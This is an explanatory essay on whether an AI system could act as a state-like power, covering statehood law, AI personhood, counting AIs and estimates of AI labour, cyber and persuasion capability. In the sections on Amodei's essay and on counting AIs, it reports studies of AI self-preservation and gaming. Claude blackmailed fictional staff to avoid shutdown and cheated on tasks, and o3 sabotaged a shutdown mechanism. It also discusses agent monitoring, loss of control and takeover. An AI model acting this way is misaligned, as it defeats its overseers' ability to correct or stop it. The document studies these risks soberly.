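# Could an AI system become a state-like power, and how could international security institutions respond?

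## What does it mean to call an AI a state-like power?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a highly capable AI system could act in world politics as a power in its own right, much as a new country would. An AI system is a trained model together with the software and computers that run it, and many copies running at once still count as one system. A state-like power is an actor that can do much of what a state can do (produce, persuade, coerce and make agreements), whether or not the law regards it as a state. It need not have a territory, a legal status or any rights.

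### Three claims that share a vocabulary

People who discuss AI and world power may mean that a state grows stronger by using AI, that an AI company comes to rival states, or that an AI system itself becomes an actor with its own aims. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the other two.

The most familiar claim is that a state's power could rise or fall with how well it harnesses and manages AI. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American research institute RAND, starts from this claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers an extreme case in which one country's military owns a vast workforce of AI geniuses and no other country has anything comparable. He likens the resulting contest to a war between humans and mice. Even in this case, the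 winner is a state, with a government that other governments can contact, threaten or sign a treaty with.

AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run the most capable AI systems. Pavel and colleagues observe that big technology companies reach across borders as older multinationals did, but also gather data on people's locations and habits and influence which information spreads. AI companies also have large investment funds and enormous computing power. Amodei includes them in his list of actors who might use AI to seize power, though he admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for an AI company's chief executive to say. He lists them after the Chinese Communist Party, the democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He thinks the companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

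Governments already give these firms a hearing that few businesses get. In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council. Altman told its members that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Council that the companies must be accountable too, saying "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Still, a company has an address and directors, and unlike a state it has a home government that can nationalise it. In one of the scenarios that Pavel and colleagues sketch, Washington seizes control of AI development, partly through nationalisation.

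In the strict sense, "state-like power" refers to an AI system itself. Pavel and colleagues write that the technology "could become a geopolitical actor", with motives and objectives quite different from those of governments and companies. No AI system is such an actor today. The nearest real case is the AI company, a non-state actor (any participant in world politics that is not a state) whose reach comes from AI. It is only an approximation, because people with ordinary human interests run it.

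People conflate the claims partly because the same machines can be involved in all of them. Suppose a company trains a system and becomes rich and influential. A military licenses the system, and its state grows stronger. Then the people responsible find that they can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, which specialists call loss of control. The system still runs in the same data centre, but a government that wants to end its behaviour now faces a different problem, because neither the company nor the military can comply with a demand to stop it.

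### The Security Council

That problem matters for the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, which consists of states and addresses its orders to states. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Council has fifteen members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. On non-procedural matters, any permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, the drafters gave the five this power because of their key roles in founding the organisation, and all five have used it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. The five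 need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a decision. Article 25 binds every UN member to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter articles that let non-members of the Council join some of its discussions without a vote mention only states. Altman and Amodei spoke to the Council as briefers, which gave them neither a seat nor a vote.

### How the comparison with a country grew up

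Ziesche (2019) presented an early version of this idea in *AI & Global Governance*, an article for the UN University's Centre for Policy Research. He asked whether a future system of governance would put AI "in the governed or governing role" and described two scenarios, which might follow one another. In one, humans and their institutions debate and decide what rights and responsibilities AI systems should have. In the other, AI systems become so intelligent and powerful that they dictate the rules. He also weighed the possible gains and losses of giving AI a place in international bodies.

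One of Ziesche's scenarios concerns an AI system's status, which humans can grant or refuse, while the other concerns its power, which it might hold regardless of the status it had been granted. A weak system could receive a seat as a courtesy, and a very strong one could have no recognition. The idea of a state-like power belongs with the scenario about power. Ziesche noted in 2019 that UN bodies had only just begun to discuss global risks from AI, while nuclear safety and climate change filled their agendas.

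By 2023 this idea had reached mainstream security research. Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI "could become an actor, not just a factor", and that humans organised in nation-states would have to work with machines of equal or greater intelligence. They offer little support for this. They say that AI could have motives of its own, that humans cannot comprehend how it "thinks", and that humans poorly understand the indirect effects of what they ask it to do. But a system can be hard to understand without having motives; the weather is one example. Their method did not test the claim either. They presented technologists, policymakers and scholars with four scenarios: American companies lead, the American government takes over, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, or a consortium of governments and industry shares the work. The experts' discussions may have prompted the warning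 that AI could become an actor, but humans are in charge in all four scenarios, so none shows what such an actor would do.

The image that made the comparison popular began with a different purpose. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, wanted to describe the good that AI could do, and first had to say what sort of AI he meant. His "powerful AI" has six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
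- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, from text and video to control of a mouse and keyboard.
- It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it on its own.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- It can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, as people do.

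He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asked how fast such an entity could solve problems in fields such as biology and economic development. He rejected both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that extra intelligence would add very little. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he wrote, and more pilots do not help once there are no more planes. Other factors limit intelligence in the same way: experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, physical laws cannot be broken, and human laws and habits slow change. He expected a clever enough workforce to find ways around many of these limits over the years.

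In 2024, Amodei used "country" to mean a quantity of skilled labour, not a state with its own foreign policy. He said as much in passing, remarking that an aligned AI (one whose aims fit those of humans) would not want to break laws or harm people to get results, and that an unaligned one belonged in a discussion of risks.

Amodei took up that discussion in January 2026. He repeated the definition and asked readers to take the image literally. In his scenario, a country of, say, 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027. Each of them is more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He casts the reader as the national security adviser of a major state and asks what the adviser should worry about. He gives five answers, and the "country" is a different kind of thing in each.

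| Amodei's worry | What the "country" is | Whose aims matter |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | A power with intentions of its own, perhaps hostile | The AI system's |
| Misuse for destruction | A supply of mercenaries who follow instructions | Those of terrorists and others who hire them |
| Misuse for seizing power | The property of an existing power | Those of a dictator or a rogue company |
| Economic disruption | A peaceful trader that outperforms everyone | Nobody's in particular |
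| Indirect effects | A source of very rapid change | Nobody's in particular |

The AI clearly behaves like a country only under autonomy risks, where it has purposes that others must discover and deal with. An AI that serves as a mercenary or is treated as property is an instrument, however dangerous. Amodei concedes that the analogy is "not perfect", because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. This is a large concession, since a perfectly obedient nation of 50 million would be a workforce or an army, and the adviser's real concern would be its owner.

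Much of this is lost when others repeat the image. Fortune (2026) led its report with the possibility that the "country" was the most serious national security threat in a century, and noted that Amodei had not said which threat of a century ago he had in mind. In the essay, the words about a national security threat describe the whole situation, including all five worries, and Amodei presents them as what a competent official would probably write. Amodei also sells the product he is describing, and a "country of geniuses" sounds useful to customers as well as threatening.

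In its strict sense, the analogy depends on whether an AI system would have aims of its own. Amodei thinks his imagined country of AIs would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so the key question for him is whether it would. He thinks models develop all sorts of strange behaviour, and that some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some of that destructive. He rejects the argument that AIs could not choose to take over because companies train them to do as humans ask. Training, he says, is closer to growing something than to building it, and models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. He also rejects the opposite argument, that training must produce a drive for power because power helps with almost any goal, which he calls a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof.

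Amodei's evidence comes partly from laboratory tests. In one, experimenters told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other leading companies often did the same. Critics object that such set-ups nearly force a model to misbehave. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that one of his examples, in which Claude cheated on tasks and then became destructive in other ways, arose in real training environments. This seems a fair answer to the charge of artificiality, but it gives less support to the comparison with a state. The tests show models defying the people in charge of them, while a state-like power would need aims that stayed fairly stable over months and across a great many copies.

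### When does something count as an actor?

It is possible to ask whether an AI is an actor without settling what, if anything, it wants. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a test that looks only at how others have to behave. An entity functions as an actor when it meets three conditions:

- Other actors must orient their behaviour around its operations.
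- They treat its outputs as decisions or actions that require a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override its influence.

The three researchers, all at Harvard, call this claim "functional, not ontological", meaning that it concerns the role a thing plays, not whether it is conscious or a person. They base it on the history of corporations and states. People bargained with companies and regulated them as actors without first establishing that they had minds, and legal doctrines of corporate personhood grew out of that practice. Diplomats likewise treat a government as a single actor, although its decisions come out of disputes between ministries and factions. By the same reasoning, an AI system could count as one actor while running as a million copies.

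Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think some AI systems already pass the test. For example, a bank freezes an account in response to a fraud-detection system, millions of drivers change route because of a navigation algorithm, and hiring managers see only the candidates that screening software lets through. Markets shape behaviour just as deeply, but they fail the test because a market is the sum of what many participants do, so nobody can attribute a decision to an identifiable source. An AI system, by contrast, has boundaries and produces particular outputs that people can contest.

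The criteria are loose enough that a set of traffic lights almost meets them, since drivers plan around the lights, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily override it. The researchers narrow the criteria by adding that the systems they have in mind also pool information from huge populations, carry built-in value judgements, work in ways that even their designers cannot fully interpret, and are so embedded in institutions that removing them is disruptive. These conditions probably exclude traffic lights, but they do not require a system to have aims. A bank's fraud filter could meet every condition and still have no aims and no power outside the bank.

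A decision made by software is usually its owner's decision as well. A customer with a frozen account can complain to the bank, which can unfreeze it, and the bank is easier to sue than the software. The condition about bypassing is therefore the most important one when the test is applied to world politics. The researchers do not apply it there themselves, since they write about liberal democracies with market economies and leave other political systems to a separate inquiry. Governments might have to plan around an AI system and respond to what it did, yet still get their way by pressuring the company that ran it. In that case the company would be the power they were dealing with. The AI system would be an actor in its own right only if pressuring the company no longer worked.

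## Could an AI meet the legal tests of a state?

An AI system that had escaped its company's control would have no standing in international law, even if governments had to plan carefully around it. It would also fail the usual legal test for a state because it would have no population or territory, though it might well be able to govern and negotiate.

The test comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Article 1 lists four qualifications: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. By 2016 only sixteen countries had ratified the treaty, all of them in the Americas, but lawyers elsewhere widely accept the list as customary law (rules that bind states because states follow them as law). *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (Vijai Kumar,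 2024) criticises the criteria as rigid, though states have applied them more loosely in practice. Somalia, for example, remained a state through the 1990s without an effective government. But Somalia was an existing state with millions of inhabitants, and it is hard to see the same leniency extending to an entity that has never had any.

### An AI against the four criteria

No rule sets a minimum population for a state. Tuvalu and Nauru, with roughly ten thousand people each, are members of the UN. The 50 million inhabitants of Amodei's imaginary country would be more than enough, but they are copies of a model, and states have always understood a population to mean human beings who live in a place. To count the copies, governments would have to accept each one as a person. If all the copies form one system, the country has a single inhabitant. If each copy is a separate person, they may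 form a people, but they would need a way to make decisions together before anyone could deal with them as one actor.

In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls this a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as a chatbot with a silicone face. Even a genuine grant of citizenship would only have added one resident to Saudi Arabia.

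Territory is a harder obstacle. An AI's computers are already in some country, and Article 9 of the Convention extends a state's jurisdiction to all the inhabitants of its territory. Buying the land under a data centre would make the AI, or whoever held the title for it, a landowner subject to local law. Building an artificial platform would not solve the problem. In 1978 a court in Cologne rejected the statehood of Sealand, a self-declared principality on an old wartime platform in the North Sea, partly because it held that a man-made structure was not territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out national claims in orbit.

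The remaining options are land that a state gives up willingly and land that breaks away from a state. If an AI seized an island, it would control the island but have no legal title to it. The parties to the Montevideo Convention agreed in Article 11 not to recognise territory gained by force. The drafters had conquest by states in mind, but governments would be very unlikely to treat an AI more leniently.

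Government is the criterion an AI could most plausibly satisfy. Suppose the people of an island country vote to hand its administration to an AI system, which then collects taxes, runs the courts and commands the police. The country remains a state because it still has its people and land, but the AI is only its government. International law distinguishes a state from its government, which is why a country's debts and treaties generally survive a coup. The state would likewise continue if the islanders later dismissed the AI.

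The UN has been in much the same position. From 1999 to 2002, a UN mission held full legislative and executive authority in East Timor. Governing the territory did not make the UN a state, and East Timor became independent when the mission handed over power in May 2002.

The islanders might be unable to dismiss the AI. Their country would probably still qualify as a state, because the Convention does not require a government to be democratic, and the AI would represent it abroad. The AI would control a state but would not legally be one itself, which is about as close as an AI could come to statehood under present law.

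Lawyers usually take the remaining criterion, capacity to enter into relations with other states, to mean independence: an entity must be able to conduct foreign relations without another state's permission. The ability to draft a treaty in any language would therefore not be enough. When Japan set up Manchukuo in occupied north-eastern China in 1932, most governments refused to recognise it because they regarded it as a Japanese creation. An AI is less independent than Manchukuo was if a company can retrain it and a government can order the company to switch it off. If the company and the government lost that control, the AI would be independent in fact, but it would still need governments willing to deal with it as an equal, so its capacity would depend partly on recognition.

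### Does recognition make a state?

International lawyers have two main theories of how an entity becomes a state. Under the declarative theory, an entity that meets the criteria is a state, and other states merely acknowledge the fact. The Montevideo Convention follows this theory. Article 3 makes a state's political existence independent of recognition, and under Article 6 a state that recognises another simply accepts its legal personality (its capacity to hold rights and duties in law). Under the constitutive theory, recognition makes a community a person in international law. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim gave this theory its classic form in the early twentieth century.

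If the declarative theory is right, friendly governments could not make an AI a state by recognising it, because it would still lack a population and a territory. Nor could hostile governments stop it from being a state if it somehow met all the criteria. The AI's power would not affect its status either. Under Article 4 of the Convention, a state's rights depend on its existence as a legal person, not on its power to enforce them. How much power an AI could hold without being a state is a separate question.

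The constitutive theory gives governments more discretion, and in principle they could treat an AI system as a state even though it has no land or people. But each government decides for itself whom to recognise, so the United States might treat an American AI as a state while China treats it as software. Critics of the theory have long objected to this kind of inconsistency in disputes over human states. Critics of the declarative theory reply that a state nobody recognises can do very little with its status. Both objections seem fair, and in practice governments consider both the facts and their own interests.

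A government that had to negotiate with an AI, say over control of a power grid, would not recognise it as a state by doing so. Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention allows tacit recognition, but only through an act that implies an intention to recognise. States negotiate ceasefires with rebel groups on the understanding that negotiating does not imply recognition.

### Joining the United Nations

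Only states can join the UN. Under Article 4 of the Charter, an applicant must be a peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgement, is able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council must first recommend the applicant, and any of its five permanent members can veto the recommendation. The General Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, advised in 1950 that the Assembly cannot admit a state without the Council's recommendation. In April 2024 twelve members of the Council voted to recommend Palestine, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

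Any permanent member could therefore keep a new AI-run country out of the UN for as long as it liked. An existing member that handed its government to an AI would not have to apply, because its membership would continue, but other states could still dispute who was entitled to represent it. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, Afghanistan stayed in the UN, but envoys of the overthrown government kept its seat for years.

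### Standing without statehood

Plenty of bodies take part in international affairs without being ordinary UN member states, and their rights vary a good deal.

| Body | What it is | What it can do | Where its standing comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | The central authority of the Catholic Church, legally distinct from Vatican City | Sign treaties, exchange ambassadors with most states, observe at the UN | Centuries of practice, which continued when it held no territory between 1870 and 1929 |
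| Order of Malta | A Catholic order with medical missions, which lost Malta in 1798 | Keep diplomatic relations with more than 100 states, issue passports, observe at the UN | Recognition by individual states |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | A private association under Swiss law | Visit prisoners of war, work under immunities in many countries, observe at the UN | The Geneva Conventions and agreements with governments |
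| Taiwan | An island with its own government and about 23 million people | Run its own foreign and trade policy, with full diplomatic relations with about a dozen states | Effective self-government and limited recognition |
| United Nations | An organisation of states | Make treaties and bring claims for injuries to its staff | Its Charter and the functions that states gave it |

The UN's place in the table is based on the International Court's 1949 opinion on Reparation for Injuries. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether the UN itself could claim compensation after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The Court said it could, reasoning that the UN could not do the work that states had assigned to it without international personality. This did not make the UN a state or give it a state's rights, because legal persons differ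 in their nature and in the extent of their rights, according to the needs of the community. The Court also held that the UN could claim against a state outside its membership, because the fifty founding states represented the vast majority of the international community and could together create a legal person that other states had to accept.

This reasoning would allow an AI to have a few rights suited to a particular job. For example, if governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models and wanted an AI system to check compliance, their treaty could let the system enter data centres, receive confidential records and report violations in its own name.

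The International Committee of the Red Cross looks like the closest model for how an AI could gain international legal standing. It began as a private body under Swiss law, and states later wrote its tasks into treaties. A foundation or company that ran an AI could follow the same path, though the standing would then most likely belong to that organization rather than to the AI. The Holy See and the Order of Malta are poor models because their standing grew out of centuries of relations with governments. Taiwan is an even poorer one because it has the people, land and government that an AI lacks. In every case except perhaps Taiwan's, standing depends on the consent of states, and an AI would need that consent too.

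### Personhood in national law

An AI could more easily gain some kind of legal status under national law than as a state. A legal person in national law can own property, make contracts and sue, as a company does. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI this status, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He adds that if one state did so, others would probably recognise the result. This would be like recognising a company registered abroad, and would not give the AI the diplomatic standing of a state.

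He says the law treats non-humans as persons on two grounds. The first is instrumental, because it is convenient to have a single party to tax or sue. The second is inherent and depends on the entity's moral worth. He thinks AI currently satisfies neither. His precedents for truly non-human persons are temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the legal person in the river cases is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river itself remains an object. If they are right, these precedents support AI personhood less than they seem to, because humans act on behalf of every entity he lists.

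Alexander and colleagues report that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. They expect this to cause trouble for some future systems, because people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and the law doesn't allow either with an object. They separate fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they already are. They call the second kind of status "legal identity". The distinction resembles the dispute over statehood, with companies fitting the constitutive view and human beings the declarative view. It matters in practice because a legislature can abolish a company but is not supposed to be able to abolish a human being's claim to life and liberty.

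*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) challenges this distinction. It treats every form of personhood as a status that a community confers, and argues that a community can separate the usual rights and duties and give an AI only the useful ones. This view fits the Reparation opinion well, but it leaves open who decides which rights and duties are useful, and for whom.

Legislators have so far shown little interest in making AI a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would make them responsible for damage they cause. But according to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), Idaho and Utah have declared by statute that AI is not a legal person.

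The main objection is that owners could escape blame by hiding behind an artificial person. The legal scholars Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned of this, and critics now call it "responsibility laundering". In Chesterman's example, a driverless car is its own legal person, so the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Companies already carry some of this risk, but courts can reach the human shareholders and managers behind a company in cases of fraud. Chesterman would rather make AI actions traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require insurance or other funds to cover harm.

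*Beyond Personhood* (2025) adds that AI has no interests for legal status to protect. This is a good reply to arguments that base personhood on moral worth, but it does not address the argument that personhood would be convenient. Brensing (2026) argues for limited personhood as a basis for cooperation between humans and AI, and a pilot that uses EU limited companies is under development. Until the pilot produces results, there is little evidence to weigh against the worry about blame.

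### Which AI did it?

To hold an AI responsible, a court would first have to decide where one AI ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who asks an assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the services involved will acknowledge the AI agent that approved the connection as its own.

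Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI entities into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on whatever misbehaved. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one also fails, and the law should treat the pair as a single agent. On this view, the number of AIs depends on how their goals fit together, not on the number of machines or copies.

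Goals are hard to observe from outside. Copies can split up and pursue different tasks, models from rival companies can work as a team, and an agent's parts can change one by one until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. But the models may only have been reacting to dramatic wording, and the result does not establish that a million copies would pursue one foreign policy.

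Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager issues limited permissions to other AIs, such as spending up to $100. A bank can check those permissions within moments in a public registry. The law treats anything an AI does with an A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so nobody has to decide whether two copies of an AI are the same agent. The registry also provides thin identity by linking each A-corp to a human owner, who normally can lose only what he or she has invested.

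The solution to thick identity is more speculative. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own. They predict that A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail, and that the survivors will behave like coherent agents. But the markets in question do not yet exist, and plenty of human companies survive for decades with quarrelling boards. There is no obvious reason why A-corps should be less divided. The registry would be useful even if the prediction proved wrong.

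Arbel and colleagues consider the danger that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to turn on humans, and that A-corps would help it collect them. They reply that an A-corp's assets could be legally confiscated, and that other A-corps with a stake in trade would help resist a rogue. They also want countries to recognise each other's A-corps, as they do ordinary companies. Lynn LoPucki, an earlier critic of companies run by algorithms, feared that they would move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues would address this by making registration a condition of access to American markets and to compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems need, which should work on an AI pursuing legitimate business.

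An AI with no owner would most resemble a state, but it falls outside the scheme. Arbel and colleagues would leave it cut off from banks and short of compute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar plan, in which nobody can register an agent set up to act on its own behalf. If an agent loses its human principal, it keeps its authority only until its credentials expire or it goes too long without checking in, and every system in the scheme then refuses it. The paper leaves open whether the law should instead recognise such an agent as a person. The plan works only if the AI cannot get what it needs elsewhere, for instance from a government willing to shelter it.

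## How much of a state's power could an AI system hold?

Shutting an AI out of banks and official registries would weaken it only if it depended on them. States can do much for themselves because they have workers, tax revenue, armed forces, influence over the public, and land and supplies. AI systems in 2026 could do a lot of skilled office work and break into weakly defended computer networks, but they had no land, and they ran on machines in buildings that some government's police could enter.

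### Work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely quoted measure of how much work a model can do on its own. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then calculate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, METR's figure was "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is a minimum because it was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

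The 16 hours are the time a person would need, and do not mean that the model can run a project unattended for two working days. Anthropic drew this distinction for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a passage reproduced on the personal website Ftrain. METR put that model's horizon at nearly five hours, yet in Anthropic's coding product 99.9% of Claude's turns ended within about 42 minutes. Users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions, whereas METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction. A 50% success rate is also low for the work of running a country. A model with an even chance of failing each task would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, though models do better on shorter tasks and sometimes correct their own errors.

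Much of this labour is already in use. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents (running copies that take actions with tools) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale Anthropic used to rate their independence, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

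People are still in charge of the agents, but they cannot watch a workforce of this size directly, so they depend on other software to detect problems. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a software monitor that checked their actions in advance blocked more than 21,000 of those decisions. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

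All these numbers come from Anthropic, which promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled how much work the agents do.

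### One data centre as a labour force

Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses can be compared with an estimate of how many AI workers a data centre could run. The estimate below assumes a power supply of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It uses round assumptions for current hardware and has a low and a high case.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt |
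| Power per AI chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling | 2 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of chips running agents | 50% | 80% |
| Copies running per chip, on average | 1 | 10 |
| Copies running at once | 250,000 | 4 million |
| Running time per copy per year | 8,760 hours | 8,760 hours |
| Human hours of work done per hour of running | 0.5 | 5 |
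| Human hours of work done per year | 1.1 billion | 175 billion |
| Equivalent full-time workers, at 1,800 hours each | about 610,000 | about 97 million |

Estonia's labour force is roughly 750,000 people. The data centre does about four-fifths as much work as they could in the low case, and about 130 times as much in the high case. Most of the gap comes from two guesses that each vary by a factor of ten. One is the number of copies per chip, which depends on the size of the model and how much text each copy keeps in memory. The other is the value of an hour's running, which depends on how often the copy gets stuck or has to redo its work. Even the lowest speed in Amodei's description, ten times a human's, would double the high result. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need between 6 and 60 megawatts, a small part of such a site's power.

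The comparison with Estonia overstates what the data centre could do. Many Estonians are builders, nurses, drivers or farmers, and the copies cannot do those jobs without bodies. Because the copies come from the same model, they also tend to make the same mistakes, so 250,000 of them checking one another would miss errors that a mixed group of people would catch. The estimate also assumes there is demand for a billion hours of office work.

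Human supervision reduces the total further. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found human code review had become the bottleneck in its own work, which is an instance of Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if AI does nine-tenths of a job 100 times faster and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. An AI outside human control would not have to wait for reviewers, but nobody would catch its mistakes.

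### Money

At $10 an hour, the low estimate of 1.1 billion hours would be worth $11 billion a year, about a quarter of Estonia's national income. The money would go to whoever owned the data centre. Earning money this way is the ordinary business plan of an AI company. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in advanced AI that turns into lasting dominance because the leader's gains help it extend its lead.

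An AI acting on its own account would find it harder to get money and computers. It could not compel people to pay taxes, as a state can, so it would have to sell its work, steal, or persuade people to give it money. A data centre of this size costs tens of billions of dollars, including chips, and anyone selling that much equipment would want to know who was buying it. The AI could rent small amounts of computing power with money it stole or earned from freelance work, which might be enough to keep it running but not to make it rich.

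### Cyber operations and armed force

The best evidence that AI systems can coerce anyone comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. The Last Ones, a test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and AISI expects that more tokens would have produced better results.

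The simulated company was an easy target. It had no staff defending the network and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once inside their networks. It could not say whether well-defended businesses were at risk.

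Mythos Preview also failed a test called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, although it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers rather than the control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes tests soon afterwards in which Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

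AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, which is only one part of a real operation.

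AI agents also broke into real organisations' networks in 2026, so the danger extends beyond simulations. A network attack can shut down a hospital's computers or a power station, and the threat of one could win concessions, but it cannot occupy a town or keep soldiers out of a data centre. Governments use AI to analyse intelligence and guide drones, but the governments own the weapons, and people fuel, arm and repair them. An AI would command armed force only if a government or an armed group connected it to weapons and kept them working.

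### Persuasion

An AI that cannot compel people might still persuade them to help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at AISI, measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain moved when they discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

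Shifting a paid volunteer's answer on a scale is much easier than getting an engineer to ignore a shutdown order. The study does show that a developer can deliberately make an AI more persuasive, and an AI can hold millions of conversations at once. A government can back its message with schools, broadcasters and the police. The AI's advantage depends on access to people, which it currently gets through a company's app that the company can shut down.

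### Chips, electricity and repair

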